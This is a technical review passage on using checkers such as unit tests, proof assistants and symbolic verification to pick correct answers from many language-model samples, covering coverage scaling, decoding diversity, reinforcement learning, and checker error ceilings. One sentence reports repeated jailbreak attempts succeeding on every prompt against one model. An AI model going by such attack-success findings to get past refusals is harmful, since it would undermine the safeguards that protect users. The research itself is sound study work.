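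In one of their training examples, the input is 90a − 319a² − 36a³ − a⁴ and the target is h = a² + 18a − 5. Expanding −h² − 5h gives the input, so the target is correct. If the model writes −18a instead of 18a, the answer fails, because the outer polynomial must begin with −h² to produce −a⁴, and −h² would then contain +36a³ instead of the input's −36a³. Finding a decomposition is NP-hard for polynomials in several variables, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but checking one only requires substitution and expansion.

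The models predicted operators correctly about 94% of the time and numbers about 90% of the time, but signs only 52% to 53% of the time. Beam search therefore tends to vary the signs and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Lee and colleagues explain that choosing a token with probability 0.1 over one with probability 0.9 divides the output's probability by nine, while choosing a sign with probability 0.45 over one with probability 0.55 divides it by only 1.22. Changing about eleven signs lowers the output's probability as much as choosing one unlikely operator.

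For polynomials in two variables, accuracy rose from 11% with greedy decoding to 69% when a problem counted as solved if any of 30 beam candidates was correct. The two settings also differ in search width, but near-random accuracy on signs suggests that likelihood would do little to identify the correct candidate. Lee and colleagues say that a beam of about 30 can cover most viable combinations of signs because answers usually contain fewer than ten signs. That seems optimistic if all the signs are uncertain, since five signs have 32 combinations and nine have 512.

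They then trained the model to rank correct answers higher in the beam. Their method adapts group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem. Standard versions sample these answers at random, while this one takes them from a beam. A wrong answer gets a reward of zero, and a correct one gets exp(−rank/w), where w is the beam width. In the beam of 32 used for training, a correct answer gets 0.97 in first place and 0.37 in last. The method subtracts the beam's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

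Before this training, which used only 200 problems, the smallest of three six-layer models solved 26.1% of test problems with a beam of 30. Afterwards, it solved 26.0% with a beam of 16. That was the best case. The beam width needed for the same accuracy fell by an average of 39% for the smallest model, 22% for the middle one and 27% for the largest. Without the rank term in the reward, the reductions were 31%, 15% and 11%, so much of the benefit came from training on which candidates were correct.

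Lee and colleagues estimate that halving the beam width cuts the computation for beam search by 75%, because a beam of width k compares k² extensions at each step. But the network runs only once for each partial output, so its computation falls by half. A correct answer still had to be somewhere in the beam to count, so the training reduced the number of candidates to check, but a checker was still needed.

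### Programs that pass tests

For computer programs, the usual checker is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex models on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Their strongest model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability from a pool of 100 raised this to 44.5%. Using the tests to choose from the pool raised it to 77.5%, the share of problems for which at least one sample passed.

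Ranking by likelihood therefore achieved about 17% of the possible gain over a single sample. The 77.5% figure is the share of problems for which at least one sampled program passed, because the same tests selected and graded the programs. Someone using an autocomplete tool wouldn't have those tests, so Chen and colleagues also looked for ways to choose a program without them.

For the original Codex, ranking programs by summed log-probability could be slightly worse than choosing one at random. Chen and colleagues also tried ranking them by the probability a second model assigned to the problem description, given each program. This was better than choosing at random but worse than ranking by average log-probability.

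A separate experiment used different tests for selection and grading. Chen and colleagues took programming problems from APPS, where each problem description includes three examples of inputs and correct outputs. They drew 1,000 samples per problem from Codex, kept those that passed the three examples, and graded them on the full set of tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Difficulty | One unfiltered sample | One sample that passed the examples | Any of 1,000 samples |
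|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14 | 22.78 | 25.02 |
| Interview | 0.14 | 2.64 | 3.70 |
| Competition | 0.02 | 3.04 | 3.23 |

When the pool contained a correct program, filtering led to one 91% of the time for introductory problems, 71% for interview problems and 94% for competition problems (the middle column divided by the last). The three examples eliminated most of the wrong candidates from this model, though they can't prove that a program is correct. The remaining problem was that Codex rarely produced a correct solution to the harder tasks, as the last column shows.

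HumanEval is now too easy to show much benefit from selection, because by 2024 leading models were solving about 90% of its problems on the first attempt.

### Proofs checked by Lean and Isabelle

In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write complete proofs for the proof checker Lean. The model starts each attempt from scratch, and Lean checks every result. An attempt counts only if it compiles, leaves no goals unproved and contains the original theorem word for word, which prevents the model from proving an easier one.

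On miniF2F, a test set of 244 problems drawn mainly from high-school competitions, the model solved 89.8% with 32 attempts per problem and 93.0% with 2,048. PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university competition, was much harder. The model solved 48 of them with 32 attempts per problem, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. These figures measure coverage and don't measure how much the checker gains over ranking by likelihood.

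Increasing the number of attempts 64-fold roughly doubled the number of PutnamBench problems solved, but 86% remained unsolved. The average attempt contained about 18,700 tokens, so 2,048 attempts would use about 38 million tokens per problem.

Sampling more attempts doesn't always make up for a weak generator. In the January 2026 PutnamBench rankings included in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), an older system solved 8 problems with 3,200 attempts per problem, while GPT-5 solved 28 with one attempt that allowed ten tool calls.

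Besides using Lean to accept or reject proofs, many newer systems use its error messages to revise them. Goedel-Prover-V2, another open model, solved 43 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts and 57 when it could correct its errors. Corrected attempts are longer, so the two results did not use equal computation. Leang and colleagues estimated that 1,024 fresh attempts by their model required slightly less attention computation than 184 corrected attempts by Goedel-Prover-V2. Their model solved 88 problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86. The models also differed, so this result doesn't settle whether correcting or restarting is better.

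By October 2026, agents built on leading general-purpose models had solved all or nearly all of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, solved 669 with EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 to divide a proof into parts, assign them to other copies of the agent, and revise the plan as results come back. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, solved all 672 with Opus 5 at an average cost of $4.72 per problem. The median problem took seven compilations before the accepted submission, and the most difficult took 56.

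The seven-compilation result used much stronger models as well as feedback from Lean, so comparing it with 2,048 independent attempts doesn't measure how much each contributed to the gain in efficiency. Agents have had similar success with proofs about software. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), they proved every theorem in a program-verification benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each.

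These agents still choose among candidates. EasyProver can try several next steps at once, keep one that Lean accepts and discard the error messages from the others. In one example, the successful step was about 30 tokens long, while the record of all the trials was about 30,000. The agent could then continue without filling its limited context with failed attempts.

*Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes a system that makes a similar selection in Isabelle, another proof assistant. A language model proposes several commands for the next step, and Isabelle tests each one. The system then keeps a beam of partial proofs, ranked by fewest remaining goals instead of by probability, with ties going to the shorter proof. A learned reranker can change the order in which Isabelle tests the commands, but it can't override a rejection.

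The number of remaining goals is only a rough guide to progress. Induction, for example, often replaces one goal with two, so ranking by this number can place a useful step below a less useful one. Isabelle checks that each accepted step is valid, but not that it leads towards a finished proof.

Strong agents still fail to find some proofs. Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test by translating working Rust programs into Lean and generating statements about the programs' behaviour. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%), with a limit of 30 minutes each.

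### When the gain is large

The largest gains occurred when the model could produce a correct answer but often ranked a wrong one above it.

If the pool rarely contains a correct answer, training on more varied problems can help far more than adding a checker. Lample and Charton trained one version of their network only on integrals that SymPy could find, then tested it on integrals made by differentiating random functions. It solved 10.9% with greedy decoding and 17.2% with a beam of 50 checked candidates. A version trained on both kinds of problem, plus a third set built by integration by parts, solved 98.1% with greedy decoding.

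The gain also depends on the kind of error. A wrong coefficient or sign leaves most of the answer intact, so a correct version may differ by only a few tokens. A missing term or an unsuitable proof strategy can require changes throughout the answer, and a beam of small variations may not include a version with those changes.

A checker also needs a test it can apply without knowing the answer. For integrals, differential equations and polynomial decompositions, the problem supplies that test, and a formal theorem states exactly what a proof must establish. A programming request in plain English usually doesn't define every correct output, so someone has to add examples, tests or a formal specification before a program can check the candidates.

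## How do the number and variety of candidates affect the gain?

Extra candidates help a verifier only if they raise coverage, the chance that the pool contains a correct answer. A few samples are enough on problems the model often solves, but on the hardest ones coverage can keep rising for thousands of samples. The candidates also have to differ, because a copy of a wrong answer fails the same test as the original.

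### Coverage for one problem and for many

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.27, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.73¹⁰, or about 0.04, so coverage is 96%. For small p, reaching 95% coverage takes about 3/p attempts, which is 300 if p is 0.01 and 30,000 if p is 0.0001.

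Coverage for a set of problems is the average of this formula over their values of p. Using the average p instead overestimates coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) illustrates this with samples that Brown and colleagues drew from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 128 competition mathematics problems. The model's average solve rate was 27%. If every problem had that rate, ten attempts would cover 96% of them, but the measured rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

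A simple mixture has the same effect. If half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.04, the average is again 0.27. Ten attempts cover 99.9% of the first half but only 34% of the second, for an overall coverage of 67%. The easy problems yield about five correct answers each, but only one per problem is needed for coverage.

Some of the 44 hard problems could be solved with more samples. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Their best method for choosing an answer without a checker gained less than one point, so nearly all the benefit of the extra samples depended on recognising the rare correct ones.

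Automatic tests can turn such gains in coverage into solved problems. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

### Why a few hard problems produce a power law

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed a simple curve over several orders of magnitude:

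−log(coverage) ≈ a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the task. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so each tenfold increase in N divides that share by the same factor, which is about 2 when b = 0.3. The curve fit Lean proofs poorly, and it did not apply to the Pythia family of small models on competitive programming, where 10,000 samples per problem produced no correct program.

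Within a model family, the curves had similar shapes but started at different points along the logarithmic axis for the number of samples. Switching to a stronger model in the family therefore had roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of samples by a constant.

The power law is surprising because the failure rate for a single problem, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems and explained the slower average by the spread of difficulty. Suppose the values of p are uniform between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

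∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

Ten attempts leave 9% of the problems unsolved, and a hundred leave 1%. For a single problem with a success probability of p = 0.5 per attempt, the failure rate would be 0.1% after ten attempts and almost zero after a hundred.

After N attempts, most of the unsolved problems are those whose chance p of being solved in a single attempt is below about 1/N, so further progress depends on how many problems are that hard. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C × p^(b−1), the unsolved share approaches C × Γ(b) × N^(−b), where Γ(b) is a constant for a given b. The proof approximates (1 − p)^N as e^(−Np) for small p. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in coverage implies this density near p = 0. A smaller b means more problems with p close to zero and slower progress.

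The power law disappears without the tail. Schaeffer and colleagues examined earlier experiments in which researchers repeatedly tried to make models comply with harmful requests. The success rate followed a power law for several leading models, but attacks on Llama 3 8B eventually worked on every prompt, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law. Coverage instead levels off below 100% if the model has no chance of solving some problems.

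This explanation suggests that coverage can be forecast by estimating the spread of p from a few samples, then calculating what more samples would achieve. On synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b this way with about a tenth of the error of fitting a curve. Iyengar found no such advantage on real mathematics and programming samples. Starting from 32 samples per problem, a related method's forecasts of coverage at up to 8,192 samples were off by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for a fitted power law.

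### Distinct strings and distinct ideas

Independent samples can be identical, and a model that puts most of its probability on one output will return it repeatedly. A string with probability q appears at least once in N samples with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same formula as for coverage.

In an extreme case, when Welleck and colleagues tested the integration network on functions of the form k·exp(mx), a set of 500 samples contained only 14 distinct sequences. The network's top candidate had an average probability of about 0.92, and at that probability about 460 of the 500 samples would be the same. Beam search returned 500 distinct candidates and solved more problems than sampling at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0.

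Exact copies are rarer among long answers, but the answers still overlap. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, found that the share of tokens repeating the opening of an earlier program rose from about 11% to 17% as they sampled more programs. This measure misses programs that use the same algorithm with different variable names, so it understates how often the samples repeat an idea.

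Two answers can also diverge and then converge again. Li and colleagues forced a model to take a different token partway through an answer, and stopped generating if the new version repeated ten consecutive tokens from an earlier one. More than 85% of the stopped versions would have reached the same final answer.

A near-copy of a wrong candidate can correct a small error, such as a wrong sign in a polynomial, but a program that differs only in its variable names still uses the same unsuitable algorithm.

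### Temperature

A high temperature adds variety but lowers the accuracy of each sample, so the best setting depends on how many samples the user can draw. Suppose that at a low temperature a model solves an easy question 90% of the time and a hard question 0% of the time, while at a high temperature it solves the easy one 60% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. With one sample, the low temperature is better, with an average accuracy of 45% compared with 31%. With 100 samples, coverage (the expected share of questions with at least one correct sample) is 50% at the low temperature, because the model still never solves the hard question, and 93% at the high temperature.

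In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this trade-off for four models with up to 20 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and social reasoning. For each question, they drew about 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question had a single best temperature. As the temperature rose from zero, the success rate either fell from 100%, or rose from 0% to a peak and then fell. Some of the questions that started at 0% were easy and needed only a little randomness to get past a wrong greedy answer.

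Success rates peak at different temperatures for different questions, which suggests mixing several temperatures in one pool. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture for each sample budget. It beat any single fixed temperature by about 10% at some budgets, but choosing one temperature to suit each budget recovered much of the difference. They explain that, for a pair of questions, using two temperatures is usually worthwhile only if no single temperature gives both questions at least half their peak success rate. Hard questions were less likely to share a good temperature, but this tendency grew only logarithmically with difficulty. Spreading samples evenly over the whole temperature range did only slightly worse than using a well-tuned single temperature, so it is a reasonable choice when tuning is impractical.

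### Diverse beams and sampling without replacement

Diverse beam search is designed to keep a beam from filling up with near-copies. It divides the beam into groups and extends them in turn, lowering a token's score if an earlier group chose it at the same step. The penalty pushes later groups towards less probable text, which may not contain a different idea.

Sampling without replacement prevents exact duplicates. One version records each finished output and subtracts its probability from the branches that led to it, so the model can't produce it again. If two wrong answers have probabilities 0.92 and 0.03 and the correct answer has 0.05, two ordinary samples include the correct answer about 10% of the time, while two samples without replacement include it 63% of the time. Li and colleagues credit earlier methods of this type to Kool and colleagues (2019) and Shi and colleagues (2021).

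Their own method, distinct leaf enumeration, avoids duplicates without random sampling. It first generates a greedy answer and records every position where another token was probable enough to consider. It then takes the most probable unexplored alternative, completes the answer greedily from there, and repeats. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems for which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, produced at least one program that passed the tests.

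| Method | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 18.3 | 26.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.6 | 31.1 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| Beam search | 31.1 | 29.9 | 32.9 |
| Diverse beam search | – | 32.3 | 33.5 |
| Sampling without tokens below 5% | 32.9 | 39.6 | 47.6 |
| Distinct leaf enumeration without tokens below 5% | 38.4 | 45.1 | 52.4 |

Beam search gained almost nothing from the extra candidates, unlike on integrals, where they helped. Diverse beam search with eight candidates solved only one more problem. Sampling at temperature 1 produced varied programs, but many were bad. With so few candidates, the lower temperature was clearly better.

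Distinct leaf enumeration beat ordinary sampling with the same cutoff for improbable tokens at every pool size. The added variety didn't lower quality here, because the method explores probable alternatives first and its answers had higher log-probabilities than the sampled ones. As it continues, it has to move to less probable branches. It also never uses a token below the cutoff, so it can't find a correct answer that needs one, however long it runs. Li and colleagues suggest combining it with sampling, which could search those less likely answers.

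### When a second model helps

If N − n samples come from model A and n from model B, a problem remains unsolved with probability (1 − p_A)^(N−n) × (1 − p_B)^n, where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that a single sample from each model solves it. Replacing one of A's samples with one of B's multiplies this by (1 − p_B)/(1 − p_A). The replacement makes much difference only on problems that A still fails after many attempts, because the probability of failure is already near zero on the others.

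Iyengar turns this into an exact condition, weighting each problem by (1 − p_A)^N, the probability that A fails it N times. Giving B a small share of the samples raises coverage if the weighted average of log(1 − p_B) is lower than that of log(1 − p_A). In other words, B must do better than A on the problems A leaves unsolved, whatever B's average accuracy is.

For example, suppose a test contains equal numbers of algebra and geometry problems. Each sample from model A solves an algebra problem with probability 0.5 and a geometry problem with probability 0.01. For model B, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.1. B is far weaker overall, but ten samples from each model cover 84% of the problems, compared with 59% for twenty samples from A. Replacing B with a model that solves algebra with probability 0.5 and geometry with probability 0.005 lowers coverage to 57%, which is worse than using A alone,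 even though this model is much stronger than B on average.

Like the second partner, real models tend to fail on the same problems. On the 128 mathematics problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, two models from different companies. On 38 of the problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, mixing the models would have added about 5 points of coverage, but it added only 1.6. Failures can also overlap across many systems. All 175 systems that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 software issues.

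A second source of candidates doesn't have to be a language model. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, compared rules proposed by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with rules chosen at random. The rules were for scheduling factory jobs or for deciding how much computing work vehicles should pass to roadside equipment. In each of 100 trials per task, the model proposed 20 rules using feedback from a verifier, and a program drew another 20 at random. The rule with the best training score among those that passed the verifier was then tested on a new case.

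The best random rule beat the model's best rule in 48% of the scheduling trials and 46% of the vehicle trials. For scheduling, adding the random rules to the model's pool raised the score on the new cases by 1.52 units, more than the model's average advantage of 0.28 over random rules. For the vehicles, the merged pool did no better and perhaps slightly worse, which can happen because the rule with the best training score isn't always the best on a new case.

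This is weak evidence that variety itself helps, because the merged pool had 40 rules and the model's pool had 20. Chen, Zhang and Zhang did not compare the merged pool with 40 rules from the model alone. They also chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the language model was very small. They have registered a follow-up experiment that varies the mix of proposals directly.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow the pool?

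Reinforcement learning with a checker's verdict as the reward (RLVR) makes correct answers more likely, but it can also make the samples more alike. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the versions they started from, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models caught up and then did better with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples.

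The same training can produce both results. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and method A solves 70% of the problems while method B solves the other 30%. Each attempt succeeds half the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds on 99.9% of the problems. Training rewards method A more often, so it might raise that method's use to 95%. One-try accuracy then rises from 50% to 68%, but coverage with ten attempts falls to 82%, because the model rarely tries method B on the problems that need it.

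Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a general version of this trade-off. If each method is the only way to solve some of the problems, any shift between methods that raises one-try accuracy must lower the chance of solving at least one problem. Coverage at large N then falls below the original model's if the loss reaches the hardest problems. The theorem assumes that the model uses the same mix of methods on every problem, and Liu shows that the loss disappears if training can adjust the mix separately for each problem. Real networks lie between these two cases, so the theorem explains how a loss can arise but not how large it is in a particular network.

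*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured losses question by question, taking equal numbers of samples from each model before and after training. ProRL v2, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 48 questions that its starting model had missed but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. All eight trained models in the main comparison lost more questions than they gained, though the losses were small for models with 14 billion parameters. Some changes must be due to chance, because a question answered correctly once in 8,000 attempts can easily go unsolved in the next 8,000. But chance can produce both gains and losses, so it doesn't explain why losses outnumber gains.

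On a difficult graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy with one sample from 12% to 96%, but the model solved every question with 2,048 samples both before and after training. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, training raised the share of questions solved from 4% to 28% with one sample but lowered it from 40% to 30% with 1,024. Wu and colleagues also found that some trained models varied their wording more while their final answers became more alike, so a pool of candidates can look more diverse but contain fewer different answers.

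ProRL v2 and its starting model each solved some questions that the other didn't, which is also a reason to draw candidates from more than one model. ProRL v2 solved 2,436 of the 3,404 questions, its starting model solved 2,563, and together they solved 2,611. But the combined total uses twice as many samples as either model alone, so it doesn't show that splitting a fixed number of samples between them would solve more questions than using one model.

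### Objections to the narrowing claim

*Beyond Pass@k (2025)* argues that coverage at large N can reward guessing when answers are short numbers. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses uniformly has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The paper instead proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. Using this metric changes how some training methods rank.

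Yue and colleagues had already checked whether rare correct answers came from guessing by reading the working behind them. Among the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the reversal on programming tasks, where a guess is unlikely to pass every test. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole effect. For reranking, coverage is the right measure as long as the checker tests everything the user needs, even if high coverage is only weak evidence that the model reasons well.

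Another reply is that developers train for too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of competition problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average one-try accuracy on two other test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

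They trace the fall to training on problems that the model can already solve. Training usually draws about eight samples per problem. If one of the eight is correct, p is probably around 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is negligible. Further training on that problem can't raise coverage at 256 samples, but it can still concentrate the model's outputs on fewer solutions. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct sample, which lowers the probability of the wrong answers, coverage at 256 samples rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Early in ordinary training, some problems that the original model had never solved became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolved.

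A third proposal is to train longer with better controls. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (2025)* cites ProRL as evidence for it, because ProRL's developers reported solutions that sampling from the starting model had not produced. Wu and colleagues confirmed such gains on a few tasks, but elsewhere the same models stopped solving more questions than they had gained. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can add new solutions, but that common recipes have often lost more than they added. Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the balance could differ in the largest systems.

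### Training for coverage

One remedy is to reward the model for coverage instead of one-try accuracy. If each sample solves a problem with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its slope with respect to p, k(1 − p)^(k−1), measures how much a small improvement in p raises pass@k. For k = 8, the slope is about 7.5 when p = 0.01 and 0.06 when p = 0.5. Training for pass@8 therefore gives the harder problem about 120 times as much weight, while training for pass@1 weights the two equally.

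The weight doesn't help if the model never finds a correct answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs (2026)* points out that problems at the edge of a model's ability give standard training no reward to learn from, and proposes ordering the training problems as a curriculum. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead estimate how much each problem can still add to coverage and concentrate training on the problems that can add the most, which improved average coverage over a wide range of sample counts. They also cite Yu (2025), who argues that pass@k is more useful for diagnosing a lack of exploration than as a training goal.

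Other methods try to prevent the narrowing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary (2026)* recommends letting the model concentrate on its preferred solution for easy problems while preserving randomness for problems it only sometimes solves. Some researchers give larger rewards for correct answers to which the model assigned low probability, and *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that this improved theorem proving when many samples were drawn. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning (2026)* reports broader coverage from evolution strategies, which try random changes to a model's weights and shift the weights towards the changes that score well.

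Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, can also preserve coverage. Wu and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and the same problems. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one sample (40.8% versus 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 samples (66.9% versus 55.1%). A user who can check hundreds of candidates might therefore prefer the fine-tuned model, even though it scores lower with one sample.

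### Variety also brings in more convincing mistakes

The methods that add new correct answers also add new wrong ones. With a fixed test suite, a pool of 500 different wrong programs is more likely to contain one that passes because of a gap in the tests than a pool of 500 copies of the same wrong program. If each candidate independently has a 1% chance of being wrong and still passing, a pool of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such candidate, by the same formula as coverage.

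Some wrong answers pass several checks. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. Stronger generators can make the problem worse. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. An exact checker rejects all of these answers, so a more varied pool only adds checking time. An imperfect checker may accept some of them, so a user who keeps adding candidates can receive a wrong answer even when the pool contains a right one.

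## What happens when the checker accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones?

If a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, accuracy has a ceiling that extra samples can't raise. The ceiling is lowest on hard problems, where wrong candidates far outnumber right ones. Rejecting right answers does less harm if it happens at random, because another correct sample may pass. But if the checker rejects every correct answer to a problem, more sampling won't help.

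### The precision ceiling

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The checker accepts a correct candidate with probability τ (its true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability f (its false-positive rate). One attempt gives an accepted correct answer with probability a = τp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability

s = τp + f(1 − p)

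The checker accepts at least one of N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. If the system then returns an accepted candidate at random, that candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many others passed. Multiplying the two gives the formula that Iyengar proves:

P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the success rate approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. The formula also holds for a system that samples until one candidate passes or it reaches N attempts.

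The table uses a checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. By 1,000 candidates, success has reached its ceiling in every row.

| Solve rate p | Success, 10 candidates | Success, 100 candidates | Success, 1,000 candidates | Coverage, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.8% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 43.5% | 50.3% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 63.2% |

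With the same checker, accepted answers are usually correct on the easiest of these problems and usually wrong on the hardest. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by τ/f, the ratio of the checker's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate, which is 100 here. At a solve rate of 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 100:9, so about 92% of accepted candidates are correct. At a solve rate of 0.1%, the odds rise only from 1:999 to 100:999, so about 9% are correct. Reaching a 90% ceiling on the hardest problems would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

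False positives matter less in small pools. Iyengar proves that they lower success by at most N × f, so with ten candidates and a 1% false-positive rate, the loss is at most 10 percentage points. In the middle row, the loss is less than half a point with ten candidates but 50 points with 1,000.

### Why a weak model may never match a strong one

Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured this ceiling for programs using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. The original tests served as the checker, and the extended tests decided whether a program was really correct. For each model, the team collected at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

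One problem was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted each number to an integer, turning 2.5 into 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but it failed the extended tests.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the extended tests. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of 321 MBPP+ problems, less than 90% of the passing programs were correct. Incorrect passing programs also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct ones.

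This limits how well many samples from a weak model can replace a strong one. If the strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the weak model's precision ceiling, the weak model can't catch up, however many samples it generates. Stroebl and colleagues found several models whose ceilings were below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Yet a strong model's wrong programs pass the tests more often, as Iyengar's figures for Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o showed. Iyengar reused Stroebl and colleagues' programs and measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval+ and 0.95 across ten on MBPP+. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, which concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

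An example with invented solve rates shows how both can be true. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of problems and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model solves 90% and the tests accept 31% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, the weak model writes 100 correct ones and about 14 wrong ones that pass, so 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model writes 900 correct ones and 31 wrong ones that pass, so only 3% are wrong. The weak model's ceiling is therefore 88%, below the 90% the strong model gets with one unchecked attempt.

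Iyengar also tested 19 reward models, which score answers. With a fixed passing score, 16 of them accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than those from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Iyengar set a separate passing score for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared, and only 9 of the 19 still accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. The reward models had given both right and wrong answers from the larger model higher scores overall. A test suite has no passing score to adjust, so its error rates need to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

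The extended tests can be wrong. Some HumanEval problems don't specify what to do with unusual inputs, such as an empty list, so the extended tests may reject a reasonable choice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an inspection of MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, in which only about half the programs were wrong. The true ceilings may therefore be higher than Stroebl and colleagues estimated.

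### The best number of attempts when errors have a cost

If the system picks at random among accepted candidates, its chance of returning a right answer never falls as the number of attempts N grows. But it can also return more wrong answers, because it answers problems it would otherwise have left unanswered. If a wrong answer is worse than none, extra attempts can do more harm than good.

Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, with a value of 0 when nothing passed. They assumed computation was free. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared.

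Their simplified model explains why the best limit is so low. It uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Easy problems make up 58% of the total, and the generator solves them with probability 0.87 per attempt, compared with 0.13 for hard problems. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first program that passes. The table shows the results, with the middle columns as percentages of all problems.

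| Attempt | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Share of returned programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
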